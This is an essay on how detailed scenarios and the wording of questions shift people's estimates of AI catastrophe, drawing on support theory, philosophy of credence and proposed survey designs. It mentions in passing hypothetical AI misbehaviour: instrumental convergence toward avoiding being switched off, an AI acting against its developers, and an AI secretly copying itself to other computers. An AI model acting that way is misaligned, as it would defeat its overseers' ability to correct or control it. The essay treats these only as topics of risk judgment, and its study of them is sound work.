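Another 718 people in the experiment read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some articles described the systems in human terms, for example by mentioning "how they think", and others avoided such language. The difference in wording had little or no effect on people's views, although critics expect it to matter.

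### What experts have read

The Harvard results raise the question of how many AI experts have encountered the arguments for catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, about concepts including "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. 21% of respondents said they knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

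Experts who knew less about AI safety ideas tended to worry less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

This may be true, but people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program, and they were well informed and concerned. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

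Field also ran a randomized test, which avoids this problem. Each expert read one of four texts. One was a vivid account of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Two gave more general warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks are overstated.

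Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field could not show that the texts had any effect. One participant dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only about 22 people per text reached the last part of the survey, assuming equal groups, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The survey also measured agreement with statements rather than probability, so someone could raise their estimate of catastrophe from 2% to 6% and still strongly agree that people overstate the risk.

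### Randomized tests of arguments and scenarios

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts showed members of the American public arguments for AI risk, along with a control argument, and asked them for probabilities. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents came next, and the argument that experts are worried did worst. Readers may find it easier to imagine a familiar process going wrong, though the survey did not test this explanation.

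According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, adding a counterargument after each argument reversed the effect, so that people lowered their estimates on the whole. In the firefighter experiment, by contrast, explaining a second possibility only cancelled the effect of explaining the first. The counterarguments may have had more influence because they came last, and the commenter suggested adding a response to each one in future.

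The arguments alone seem to have had a small effect. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, reports an average increase of 1.3% without counterarguments. It also reports that the response format affected people's estimates, which differed depending on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button.

The post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment that used a detailed scenario. About half of the 42 participants, who were recruited from an online group, imagined being the US president during a crisis in which China had a rapidly self-improving AI and planned to give it control of Chinese systems, including the military. All participants then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China.

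The vivid scenario may have raised estimates of the chance of cooperation, perhaps because a president facing such a crisis has an obvious reason to cooperate. The sample was tiny, and people were asked about cooperation, not catastrophe.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of detail. Its participants read about a fictional AI tool. Half of them, chosen at random, also read a description of how the tool failed, while the other half had to imagine a failure themselves. Everyone then described a possible consequence and judged how likely it was.

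A difference between the two groups would still be hard to interpret, because people who had to imagine a failure may have imagined one very different from the failure the researchers described, and so judged a different kind of consequence. The failures were also far less serious than extinction. A study could isolate the effect of detail only if both groups judged the same catastrophe.

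## Do detailed scenarios construct a probability or reveal one?

Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then raises it to 18% after reading a detailed scenario. The increase has at least four possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the person constructed both answers. They had no settled estimate, so they worked out an answer each time, and the details gave catastrophe more support the second time. Another is that the person recalled an earlier estimate. They had decided a year earlier that the probability was about 18%, gave a careless answer at first, and remembered their real view while reading.

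The person may also have learned a new fact or noticed an implication of things they already believed. For example, someone may believe that AI systems will soon run power grids, and also that nobody can reliably predict what those systems will do, without ever having put the two beliefs together. Or the person may have reinterpreted the question. If they first took "catastrophe" to mean a war against robots, and the scenario made them count a gradual loss of control as well, their 18% covers more outcomes than their 10% did.

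These explanations predict different results if researchers test the person further.

| Test | Construction | Recall | Learning | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again a month later | Answer falls back | Stays up while the belief is in mind | Stays up while the reader remembers | Stays up while the reader keeps the new meaning |
| Ask a short question after a detailed one | Answer falls back | Stays up | Stays up | Stays up |
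| Compare newcomers with people who know the arguments | Well-informed people change less, but details they already know can still move them | Only people who already had an estimate change | Newcomers change most, and known details have no effect | People who already share the writer's definition do not change |
| List ways things could go well | Answer falls | Answer moves to the same earlier belief, so it rises here too | Falls if the ways are new to the reader | Changes only if the reader changes what counts as a catastrophe |
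| Add up separately judged parts | Total exceeds the whole | Total equals the whole, if the belief is consistent | Total equals the whole, once the reader has applied the lesson | Total equals the whole, if both use one definition |

Descriptions of good outcomes provide the clearest test of whether people construct a probability or recall one. If the person really believes 18%, a text about ways to survive could remind them of that belief as well as a frightening text could, so their answer would rise after reading either one. If they are constructing an answer, the text about survival should lower it.

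Persistence is weaker evidence of a pre-existing belief than it seems, because a number someone constructed in March can become a belief they recall in April. This may be why the effect lasted a week in Craig Anderson's study.

Familiarity is ambiguous too. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007), an economics paper about decisions, describes an experiment by Fox and Clemen in which business students at Duke University judged the probabilities of various salary ranges for recent graduates. The students' answers depended heavily on how finely the researchers divided the ranges when the graduates were from Harvard Law School, but much less when they were from the students' own program. Splitting a range gives no information about salaries, so knowledge can make people less sensitive to wording even when the wording gives them nothing to learn. The larger changes among newcomers at the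 Harvard talk on AI are therefore consistent with construction as well as with learning.

### From two wordings to construction

The main argument that detailed scenarios construct a probability starts from the experiments on wording. If a person has a single *credence*, or degree of belief, in an event but gives different probabilities for two wordings of it, at most one can match the credence they already had.

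Most participants see only one wording, so the argument also depends on random assignment. Two large, randomly assigned groups should hold about the same beliefs on average. If their average answers differ by much, at least one group cannot be accurately reporting what its members believed beforehand.

This argument is sound, but it does not show which group misreported. People may have had a settled view about the short description and constructed an answer to the long one, or the reverse. The misreported number also may not have been constructed, because people can misreport a belief by rounding it or by saying what they think the researcher wants to hear.

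The argument also doesn't apply to someone who answers the same question before and after reading a scenario. Both 10% and 18% can be accurate reports of what the person believed at the time. Much of the evidence on AI arguments, including the Harvard results, consists of such before-and-after answers.

More direct evidence for construction comes from basketball. Ahn and Ergin describe a study in which Tversky and Koehler had people rate the strength of professional teams from 1 to 100 and judge the probability that a team would win at home against a particular visitor. When the ratings were used as support in the theory's formula, they accounted for 97% of the variation in the overall probabilities. A league of 30 teams allows 870 pairings of a home team and a visitor, and few fans can have an opinion ready for each. They seem to have an impression of each team and combine two of these impressions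 into a probability when asked.

Estimates of AI catastrophe may work the same way. A person can have a stable sense of how dangerous AI is without having a percentage in mind. A constructed answer can still be good. Few people know 17 × 24 by heart, but most can construct the right answer, 408, and would get the same result next week.

### Noisy beliefs and vague ones

If people have settled beliefs but report them imprecisely, one person's answers can vary. Someone who believes 12% might say 10% one day and 15% the next. But random error alone can't explain why one wording reliably gets higher answers than another.

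The reply works better if the wording shifts everyone's report in the same direction. Suppose a detailed description doubles everyone's odds of catastrophe. A person who says 5% after the short description would say about 10% after the long one, and a person who says 30% would say about 46%. The second person is still more worried. If researchers gave the same people both wordings a few weeks apart and found that their ranking stayed the same, the answers would have to reflect something stable. That might be a belief about the probability or a general impression of danger, like the fans' impressions of the teams.

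Another reply is that people's belief is a range rather than a single number. Someone who thinks the probability is between 5% and 20% could say 10% after a short description and 18% after a scenario without changing their mind, since both are in the range. Researchers could test this by asking people for the lowest and highest probabilities they would accept, and *Support Theory* extends the theory to upper and lower probabilities. If the range is a settled belief, its ends should stay at 5% and 20% whichever description the person reads. If a detailed description moves them to 9% and 33%, the person has constructed the range as well.

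Even if a person already holds a settled range of probabilities, that range doesn't explain why more detail would push their estimate toward the top of it. They would still be constructing the number they state, but within that range.

### What credences attach to

The argument for construction assumes that a person has one credence in an event, regardless of how it is described. Many philosophers reject this assumption. If a person can have different credences in the same event under different descriptions, two different numbers can both be accurate reports.

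David Chalmers argued for such a view in *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011). He was arguing against referentialism, the view that a credence is about particular things and their properties, regardless of how the person thinks of them. His earlier paper *Probability and Propositions* has an example based on Robert Louis Stevenson's story about Dr. Jekyll, who is secretly also Mr. Hyde.

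Utterson, Jekyll's lawyer, knows that Jekyll has property P and that 10% of people with P have schizophrenia. Among people with both P and Q, the figure is 90%. Utterson then sees that Hyde has Q. If referentialism is right, "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" are the same object of belief, so Utterson has just learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his probability that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 10% to 90%. But he doesn't know that Jekyll is Hyde, so raising it would be unreasonable.

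Another of Chalmers's examples concerns "Wanda Tinasky", the pseudonym of someone who wrote letters to newspapers in northern California in the 1980s. Suppose the English professor Don Foster had narrowed the author down to the novelist Thomas Pynchon or the poet Tom Hawkins, and thought each equally likely. He then found similarities to Hawkins's writing that had a 99% chance of appearing if Hawkins was Tinasky and a 1% chance if he was not. Bayes' rule takes his credence from 50% to 99%:

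0.99 × 0.5 / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

If Hawkins was Tinasky, then under referentialism "Tinasky is Hawkins" is the same proposition as "Tinasky is Tinasky". Foster was certain of that proposition from the start, so he would have had nothing to discover.

Anna Mahtani, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, traces the consequences of this idea in economics and decision theory in *The Objects of Credence* (2024). Her summary of the book, *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024), gives the example of Tom, who is confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubts that Eric Blair is, because he doesn't know that Orwell was Blair's pen name. Mahtani calls claims about credence "opaque", meaning that replacing one name with another for the same person can make a true claim false. She argues that claims about objective chance are not opaque in the same way. If there is an objective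 chance of an AI catastrophe, someone may sensibly have different credences in it under two names, but at most one of those credences can match the chance.

So far, this seems to help the defender of settled beliefs, but Chalmers's own account of what credences attach to gives less help with unpacking. He proposes that they attach to sets of "scenarios". *The Nature of Epistemic Space* defines a scenario as "a maximally specific way things might be", so the word here means a complete possibility, not a story about the future. For all Utterson knows, Jekyll and Hyde are different people, so in some scenarios "Jekyll has Q" is true and "Hyde has Q" is false. The two claims therefore correspond to different sets of scenarios and can have different credences.

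"An AI catastrophe" and "an AI catastrophe caused by a rogue system or in some other way" are equivalent by the meaning of the words alone, so on Chalmers's account they correspond to the same set, which should have one credence.

Such descriptions can have separate credences only if credences attach to something finer than sets of possibilities, such as sentences. Chalmers argues against using sentences with the example of a man in a hall of mirrors who sees hundreds of reflections of three red balls. The man wonders, without putting the thought into words, whether the ball he sees on his left is the one he sees on his right, and gives this a credence of about a third. Sentences also make it harder to explain why some probabilities must be at least as high as others. If credences attach to sets, a set must be at least as probable as any smaller set inside it, which is the rule people break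 when they judge Linda. This explanation isn't available for sentences considered just as strings of words, because they don't contain one another the way sets do.

Mahtani also considers "impossible worlds", which are descriptions of how things could not be. A theorist could represent someone who thinks the long description of an AI catastrophe is more probable than the short one by including a world where only the long one is true. She thinks this approach has serious difficulties, as do the others she considers. Even if it works, being able to represent these credences does not make them reasonable.

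The philosophical dispute is narrower than it once appeared. In *Referentialism and the Objects of Credence*, Chalmers (2016) replied to the philosopher David Braun's criticism of his argument. By Chalmers's definitions, Braun agrees that referentialism about credence is false, and their clear disagreement is over what should replace it. None of this shows that people already had two credences before an unpacking experiment, and hardly anyone can have had a view about "cancer, heart attack or other natural causes" before a researcher used the phrase.

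### Descriptions that people know to match

A voter who doesn't know that the Democrat is the incumbent can't learn it by thinking harder. Utterson is in the same position. Chalmers describes another man, Smith, who gives a complicated logical truth a probability of 50%, then raises it to 90% after getting strong evidence for it. Probability theory requires 100% from the start, because a logical truth cannot be false. But Smith has not seen a proof, and it would be harsh to call him unreasonable.

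Someone who reads a long list of dangers from AI may be a little like Smith. The list ends with "or in some other way", so it covers every AI catastrophe, but the reader may not realize this. Tversky and Koehler accepted that such failures are unavoidable, calling extensionality "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable" because nobody can think of every relevant possibility (quoted in Ahn and Ergin).

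Giving different probabilities to two descriptions that people know refer to the same event is a more serious error, and experiments rarely show people making it openly. The physicians in Tel Aviv, for example, each judged only one of the farmer's four outcomes. Hill's search planners judged both the whole and its parts, and their answers conflicted, but they may not have added up the parts.

Researchers could test this by showing people the probabilities they gave for both descriptions, asking whether the descriptions refer to the same event, and letting them change either number. People who then make the numbers equal had failed to notice the match, while those who agree that the event is the same but keep different numbers are being inconsistent by their own standard.

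The direction of the correction would also be informative. Tetlock's hedgehogs corrected their totals by returning to their original forecasts, as people with a settled belief would. The foxes moved toward the relative probabilities from the exercise, either because they had learned something or because the exercise had constructed a belief that might later have faded.

### Choices that depend on a list

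A constructed probability can also affect what people buy. Ahn and Ergin give the example of an insurance policy under which the customer pays the first $500 of the cost of surgery. A second policy provides the same cover but lists laminotomy, an operation on the spine, separately from "other surgeries". A customer might pay more for the second policy because its more detailed description makes surgery seem more likely.

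In their model, a person gives each item on a list a weight, written ν, and the item's probability is its share of the total weight:

P(E₁) = ν(E₁) / (ν(E₁) + ν(E₂) + … + ν(Eₙ))

In support theory, the judged probability of one of two items is its weight divided by the sum of both weights. Suppose "surgery" has a weight of 2 and "no surgery" a weight of 8, so the judged probability of surgery is 20%. If "surgery" is replaced by "laminotomy", with a weight of 1, and "other surgeries", with a weight of 2, the probability of surgery rises to 3/11, or 27%. A customer who cares only about the average payout would then value a policy that pays $10,000 for any surgery at $2,000 under the short description and about $2,700 under the long one.

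A dishonest broker might try to sell her the policy under the long description and buy it back under the short one, making about $700. Ahn and Ergin prove more generally that if a person's choices satisfy the standard conditions for rational choice under each description, and never form a cycle across descriptions, then the descriptions cannot affect those choices.

The broker's trick works only if the short description makes the customer stop thinking about laminotomies. Ahn and Ergin distinguish two cases. If the long list reminded her of an operation she had forgotten, the broker can't make her forget it, so she will take it into account in every later decision. But if the list only made the operation more vivid, the effect may disappear with the next description. The order of questions is therefore a useful test. When Hill's planners judged the whole again after the routes, their average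 answer hardly changed, so they had apparently learned little about the whole from judging the routes.

The model also gives "revealed" a testable meaning. *Framing contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2010), the published version, distinguishes events that are "transparent" to a person from events that are "completely overlooked". Naming a transparent event doesn't change the person's choices, because they had already taken it fully into account. A completely overlooked event has no influence until someone names it. If every route to an AI catastrophe were transparent to a reader, they would give the same probability for long and short descriptions, and there would be little reason to doubt that this probability reflected a settled belief.

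Vague descriptions can also seem more threatening than detailed ones. Ahn and Ergin imagine a driver who knows nothing about engines and overestimates how many unknown parts could break. She would pay less for a warranty once she saw the parts listed. Someone who finds AI mysterious might similarly become less worried when a scenario describes particular events instead of an unspecified danger.

### Preferences that people construct

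Psychologists reached a similar conclusion about preferences before support theory. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes preferences as often "constructed—not merely revealed" when researchers ask about them. His main evidence is preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking give opposite answers. For example, people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the bet they rejected.

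Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if a person ranks the first bet higher when asked one way and the second higher when asked the other way. This question is harder to answer for preferences than for probabilities, because there may be no fact about which bet a person should like better. An AI catastrophe will either happen or not, so one estimate of its probability can be closer to the truth than another even if the person constructed both.

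Baruch Fischhoff, who had worked on the fault trees, suggested in 1991 that whether people construct an answer or reveal one depends on the question. They may have ready answers to familiar questions, but they have to work out answers to unfamiliar ones from more basic values. Similarly, a safety researcher who has been asked for a probability of catastrophe many times probably has a number to report, and a member of the public who has never thought about it probably doesn't. So one explanation is unlikely to be right for all readers of a scenario.

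### An experiment on AI catastrophe

An experiment could separate the explanations if it controlled what participants knew and how they understood the question. Some participants would judge the probability of a precisely defined event, such as AI causing the deaths of at least a billion people before 2100. They would first sort ten short examples into those that count and those that don't, and the researchers would correct any mistakes. Another group would judge the probability of an undefined "AI catastrophe". If reading texts about AI raised estimates only in that group, the cause would be that the texts changed how participants interpreted the question.

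Participants would first give a probability and say whether they had ever settled on one before. Half would then study a fact sheet until they could pass a quiz on it. The sheet would list every claim in the later texts separately, without a story.

A week later, the researchers would randomly assign each person one of four texts. The texts would describe several ways AI could cause the catastrophe, several ways people could avoid it, both, or something unrelated. The researchers would tell participants that a computer had picked their text at random, so that nobody took it as a hint about the right answer. Half of each group would judge the probability immediately after reading. Two weeks after that, everyone would answer the same short question.

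Suppose the average answer is 10% without any text about AI. The explanations would predict results like these for people who had not seen the fact sheet, with a last column for people who had:

| Explanation | Just after the text on catastrophe | Just after the text on survival | Two weeks after the text on catastrophe | Effect of the text on catastrophe after the fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
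| Construction | 18% | 6% | 10% | A rise that fades |
| Recall of an earlier 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | Little or none |
| Learning new facts | 18% | 6% | 18% | None |
| Reinterpretation | 10% | 10% | 10% | None |

The reinterpretation figures stay at 10% because the definition leaves nothing to reinterpret. If people who had already studied the fact sheet showed a lasting rise, that would be evidence that they had noticed an implication, since they knew every claim but not necessarily how the claims fit together. The researchers could check this by asking about a related event that neither the texts nor the fact sheet mention, such as an AI system secretly copying itself to another company's computers. Someone who has understood why a system might escape control should change their answer to that question too.

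Half the participants would not judge the probability until two weeks later, because people who judged it immediately might give the same number again just because they remembered it. If the rise lasted only in those who had already given a number, they would be recalling their answer rather than what they had read.

Some participants would also judge the probability of each route to catastrophe separately, with "any other way" as the last item and instructions not to count any outcome twice. Half of them would judge the overall probability of catastrophe before the separate routes, and half afterwards. If the routes totaled 40% but the overall estimate stayed at 10% in either order, people would be constructing a separate answer to each question. If judging the routes first raised the overall estimate and the increase lasted, they would more likely have learned something or remembered a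 belief.

Recall would be the hardest explanation to confirm, because people may wrongly think they held a view all along. The best evidence would come from participants who wrote down an estimate long before the experiment. For example, a forecaster might have recorded 18% last year but say 10% when asked offhand. If she returns to 18% after reading either text, she is probably remembering her earlier estimate.

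The study would have to be large. Kestin and Soares found an average change of about 6 percentage points at their event. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, comparing two groups requires about 270 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Four texts, each with and without the fact sheet, make eight groups. Adding people who answer only at the end doubles that to sixteen groups, or about 4,300 participants. Using each person's starting estimate as a baseline would reduce the number, but comparing newcomers with experts would increase it, and the experts would be much harder to recruit.

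## Which description to trust, and how to ask

When two descriptions of the same event get different probabilities, the difference doesn't show which one to trust. After Yudkowsky complained online about an "unpacking fallacy", one reply asked whether it made more sense to talk about a "failure to unpack fallacy". The writer argued that the experiments show people are inconsistent, and that neither name is justified until someone finds out which way of asking is better.

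The argument for trusting the longer description is that it includes real possibilities people would otherwise forget. Listing the kind of fire that struck Browns Ferry would have improved any estimate of the plant's safety.

However, the total tends to rise with the number of parts, and there is no natural place to stop dividing. Redelmeier and colleagues compare this to a coastline, which gets longer as the map becomes more detailed. Someone could divide "a rogue AI system" by the country that built it, and then by year, and reach a higher total without learning anything about AI. Even one division can have a large effect. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites experiments in which students' forecasts of terrorism by Al Qaeda and by everyone else added up to 2.4 times their forecast of terrorism in general.

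Dividing an event also replaces one larger probability with several small ones, which people tend to overestimate. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. If people judge AI risks the same way, their total for a dozen unlikely routes to catastrophe will be too high even if every route is realistic.

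### Checking the answers against the facts

Unpacking usually raises a judged probability, so it should improve answers that are too low and worsen answers that are too high. In the judgments about causes of death, the separate natural causes totaled 73%, while natural causes as a whole were put at 58%. The 73% was closer to the truth, because more than nine in ten deaths in the United States have natural causes. But 58% for natural deaths implies about 42% for unnatural ones, which is far too high, and listing accidents, murders and suicides would probably have raised that figure further.

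People reported their phone calls more accurately when the question was undivided. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues asked 87 people how many calls they had made at work during the past week or the past six months. Some answered one general question, while others answered questions divided by place or time. In every comparison, the divided questions led people to overstate their calls more. The physicians who judged the farmer's prospects also gave figures that were too high, so dividing the question more finely would probably have increased their errors.

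In these cases, people judged the parts without having to make their probabilities add up to a fixed total. An experiment with coin tosses suggests that judgments can be more accurate when people are given a full list of alternatives. In 2017, researchers asked 308 students at Berkeley to judge the probabilities of different numbers of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. One version asked about a single number at a time, such as five heads versus any other result. Another listed all eleven possible numbers. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, compares the students' average answers with the true probabilities. The typical error was 6.2 percentage points when the question named one number and 3.2 points when it listed all eleven.

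A shorter list with uneven options did not help, however. When the options were "four or fewer", "five" and "six or more", the students gave each almost exactly a third, although the true probability of five heads is about 25%. So the benefit came from a complete list with options of the same kind.

Mandel and colleagues tested 50 British intelligence analysts on a problem that also had correct answers. The analysts received statistics about four fictional tribes, two friendly and two hostile, and judged which tribe a detained man belonged to. Their judgments showed unpacking effects too. Some of the analysts used a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which involves rating in a table how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. These analysts were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. But the method counts only the evidence against each hypothesis,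 so this result is weak evidence against comparing hypotheses side by side.

Correcting the numbers afterwards did help. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61%.

Nobody knows whether the probabilities people give for a short description of AI catastrophe are too low or too high, so these results give no general reason to prefer a longer description. They are more useful for deciding how to ask the question.

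### Remedies

Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, and suggest unpacking the alternatives to a favored diagnosis to reduce overconfidence. By the same reasoning, a question that lists ways an AI catastrophe could happen should also list ways to avoid one. In the invented example where the answer ranged from 6% to 18%, the answer was closer to the original 10% with both lists than with either one alone, but a different pair of lists could have left it further from 10%.

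An easier step is to state the alternative in the question. When Macchi and colleagues did this, the totals for pairs of opposite statements came close to 100%. It works less well when the alternative contains several possibilities. For the college majors, the totals stayed well above 100% even when the question named all the alternatives.

The next step is to ask for every part at once and tell people that their answers must add up to 100%. Suleymanov cites a 1974 experiment in which totals tended to exceed 100% without this instruction, probably because people treated each item as a separate yes-or-no question. The instruction makes the answers consistent, but they can still depend on which items are listed, as the doctors' answers about the actress did.

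Researchers can therefore give people several different lists and average the results, but this removes the error only if some lists raise the answer and others lower it by about as much. Suppose someone's knowledge justifies 10% for a catastrophe, but their answer moves a quarter of the way toward an equal split over the options. They will say 20% if catastrophe is one of two options, 12.5% if it is one of five, and 27.5% if four of the five options are kinds of catastrophe. All three lists raise the answer, so the average is 20%, twice what it should be. The range from 12.5% to 27.5% is still useful, because it shows how much the answer depends on the list.

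Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, try to remove the pull toward an equal split by calculation. In their model, a stated probability combines the person's underlying support for an event with an equal share for each of the n options. If the underlying figure has a weight of a, then

stated probability = a × underlying probability + (1 − a) / n

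Suppose a is 0.75, and someone's underlying figures are 10% for A and 20% for B, which cannot both happen. When asked three yes-or-no questions, the person will say 20% for A, 27.5% for B and 35% for "A or B". The first two answers add up to 12.5 points more than the third, which is the amount the equal split adds to each answer ((1 − 0.75)/2). A researcher who sees only the three answers can therefore work out that a is 0.75, subtract 12.5 points from each answer, and divide by 0.75 to recover 10%, 20% and 30%.

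Clemen and Ulu's own method uses a related property of the model, which they call interior additivity, and they report preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. But the correction is hard to apply to rare events. With a weight of 0.75, the lowest possible answer to a yes-or-no question would be 12.5%, yet the median AI researcher gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The underlying figure for that 5% answer would be 2.6% with a weight of 0.95 and zero with a weight of 0.9.

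Suleymanov's model avoids impossible answers by working with odds. For a yes-or-no question,

stated odds = (underlying odds)^λ

When λ is 1, people report their belief accurately, and when it is 0, they say 50% whatever they believe. The best single value was 0.69 for the Berkeley students and 0.23 for customers at a Pittsburgh food court who did a similar task. If someone states 5%, the underlying probability is 1.4% using the students' value and about 1 in 360,000 using the food court's. Even among the students, the best value changed with the list. It was close to 0 for the three-option list and 2.17 for one with five options, so their answers to that list were more extreme than the true probabilities.

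A correction measured on coin tosses is therefore a poor guide to how much to correct an estimate of AI risk. Both models also assume that the person has an underlying probability that can be recovered. If people come up with the number while answering, the corrected figure may not be what anyone believes.

Training may help as well. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The training covered more than unpacking, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding description effects.

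### One question, asked badly and then better

A survey might include the question "How likely is it that AI will lead to disaster, for example through a rogue system, an engineered virus or an attack on the power grid?" This question has no deadline and does not define "disaster", so one person may think of extinction and another of a week without electricity. It also lists three ways a disaster could happen without mentioning any way it could be avoided.

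A better survey would start with a precise question and no list: "What is the probability that AI will cause the deaths of at least a billion people before 2100, and what is the probability that it will not?" People would then divide 100% among six outcomes, choosing the main cause if more than one applied:

- At least a billion people die because an AI system acts against its developers' wishes.
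- At least a billion die because people use AI to kill.
- At least a billion die because of AI in some other way.
- This does not happen, because nobody builds AI that could do it.
- This does not happen, because people build such AI but safeguards work.
- This does not happen for some other reason.

Suppose someone first says 10%, then gives the first three outcomes 9%, 6% and 5%, for a total of 20%. The survey should show them both figures and ask which they prefer and why. If they had forgotten that people could use AI as a weapon, the 20% may be the better estimate. If they had already considered all three outcomes and just felt they should give each one a few percentage points, they may want to return to 10%.

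This list is balanced but not neutral. Half of its options are catastrophes, so splitting the probability equally among all the options would give catastrophe 50%. A second, randomly chosen group should get a list with one catastrophe and five ways to avoid it, where an equal split would give catastrophe 17%. If the groups' averages differ, the researchers should publish both.

### Conditional trees

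In a project on how to find good forecasting questions, the Forecasting Research Institute defined the outcome precisely and asked for its overall probability first. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They then named earlier events that would change their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening.

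The researchers turned these events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. The most useful questions concern events that are fairly likely and would change the estimate a lot. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

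This method deals with some description effects. The definition leaves little room for reinterpretation, and a list can't influence an overall estimate that people give before seeing the list. The probabilities also have to be consistent. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of extinction, a 20% chance of a warning event, and a 15% chance of extinction if that event happens. Extinction after the warning event then accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points. The other 2 come from the 80% of futures without the event, where the chance of extinction must be 2.5%. If the person had said 30% instead of 15%, they would have contradicted themselves, because extinction after the warning event would alone have a 6% chance.

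But the first estimate is still an answer to a packed question that leaves survival unexamined. The interviews may have changed how people thought about extinction, and the researchers did not compare different wordings. Some of the events are also described in unpacked form. One of the most informative is AI systems in a country freezing many people's assets, keeping them from voting, restricting their movement, cutting their internet access or legally barring them from housing or jobs. Support theory predicts that this list will make the event seem more likely than a short description would, which could also make the question look more informative than it is. The eight forecasters spent no more than a minute on each question, so they had little time to correct for this.

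### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, thinks it is a mistake to ask for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the *belief* in rolling a star is 17%. As many as four could have one, so the *plausibility* is 67%. Someone who assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones would give a probability of 33%.

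Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers give a certainty of catastrophe, C, and a certainty of no catastrophe, N, and the rest of the 100% is ignorance. The probability is then C / (C + N). This has the same form as support theory's formula, and neither shows how much evidence there is. A probability of 25% could come from 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of none, or from 0.1% and 0.3%, with 99.6% ignorance.

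In the second case, a list of dangers that doubled C to 0.2% would raise the probability from 25% to 40%, while ignorance would still be 99.5%. Reporting all three numbers would show readers that a small change in apparent evidence had caused a large change in the probability. It wouldn't prevent the change, because a list could affect how strong people say the evidence is, just as it affects their probabilities.

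The proposal also makes it harder to combine experts' opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2% by one standard rule and 3% by another, though the second rule also gives a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that analysts have had more practice with probabilities and that the new figures are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".
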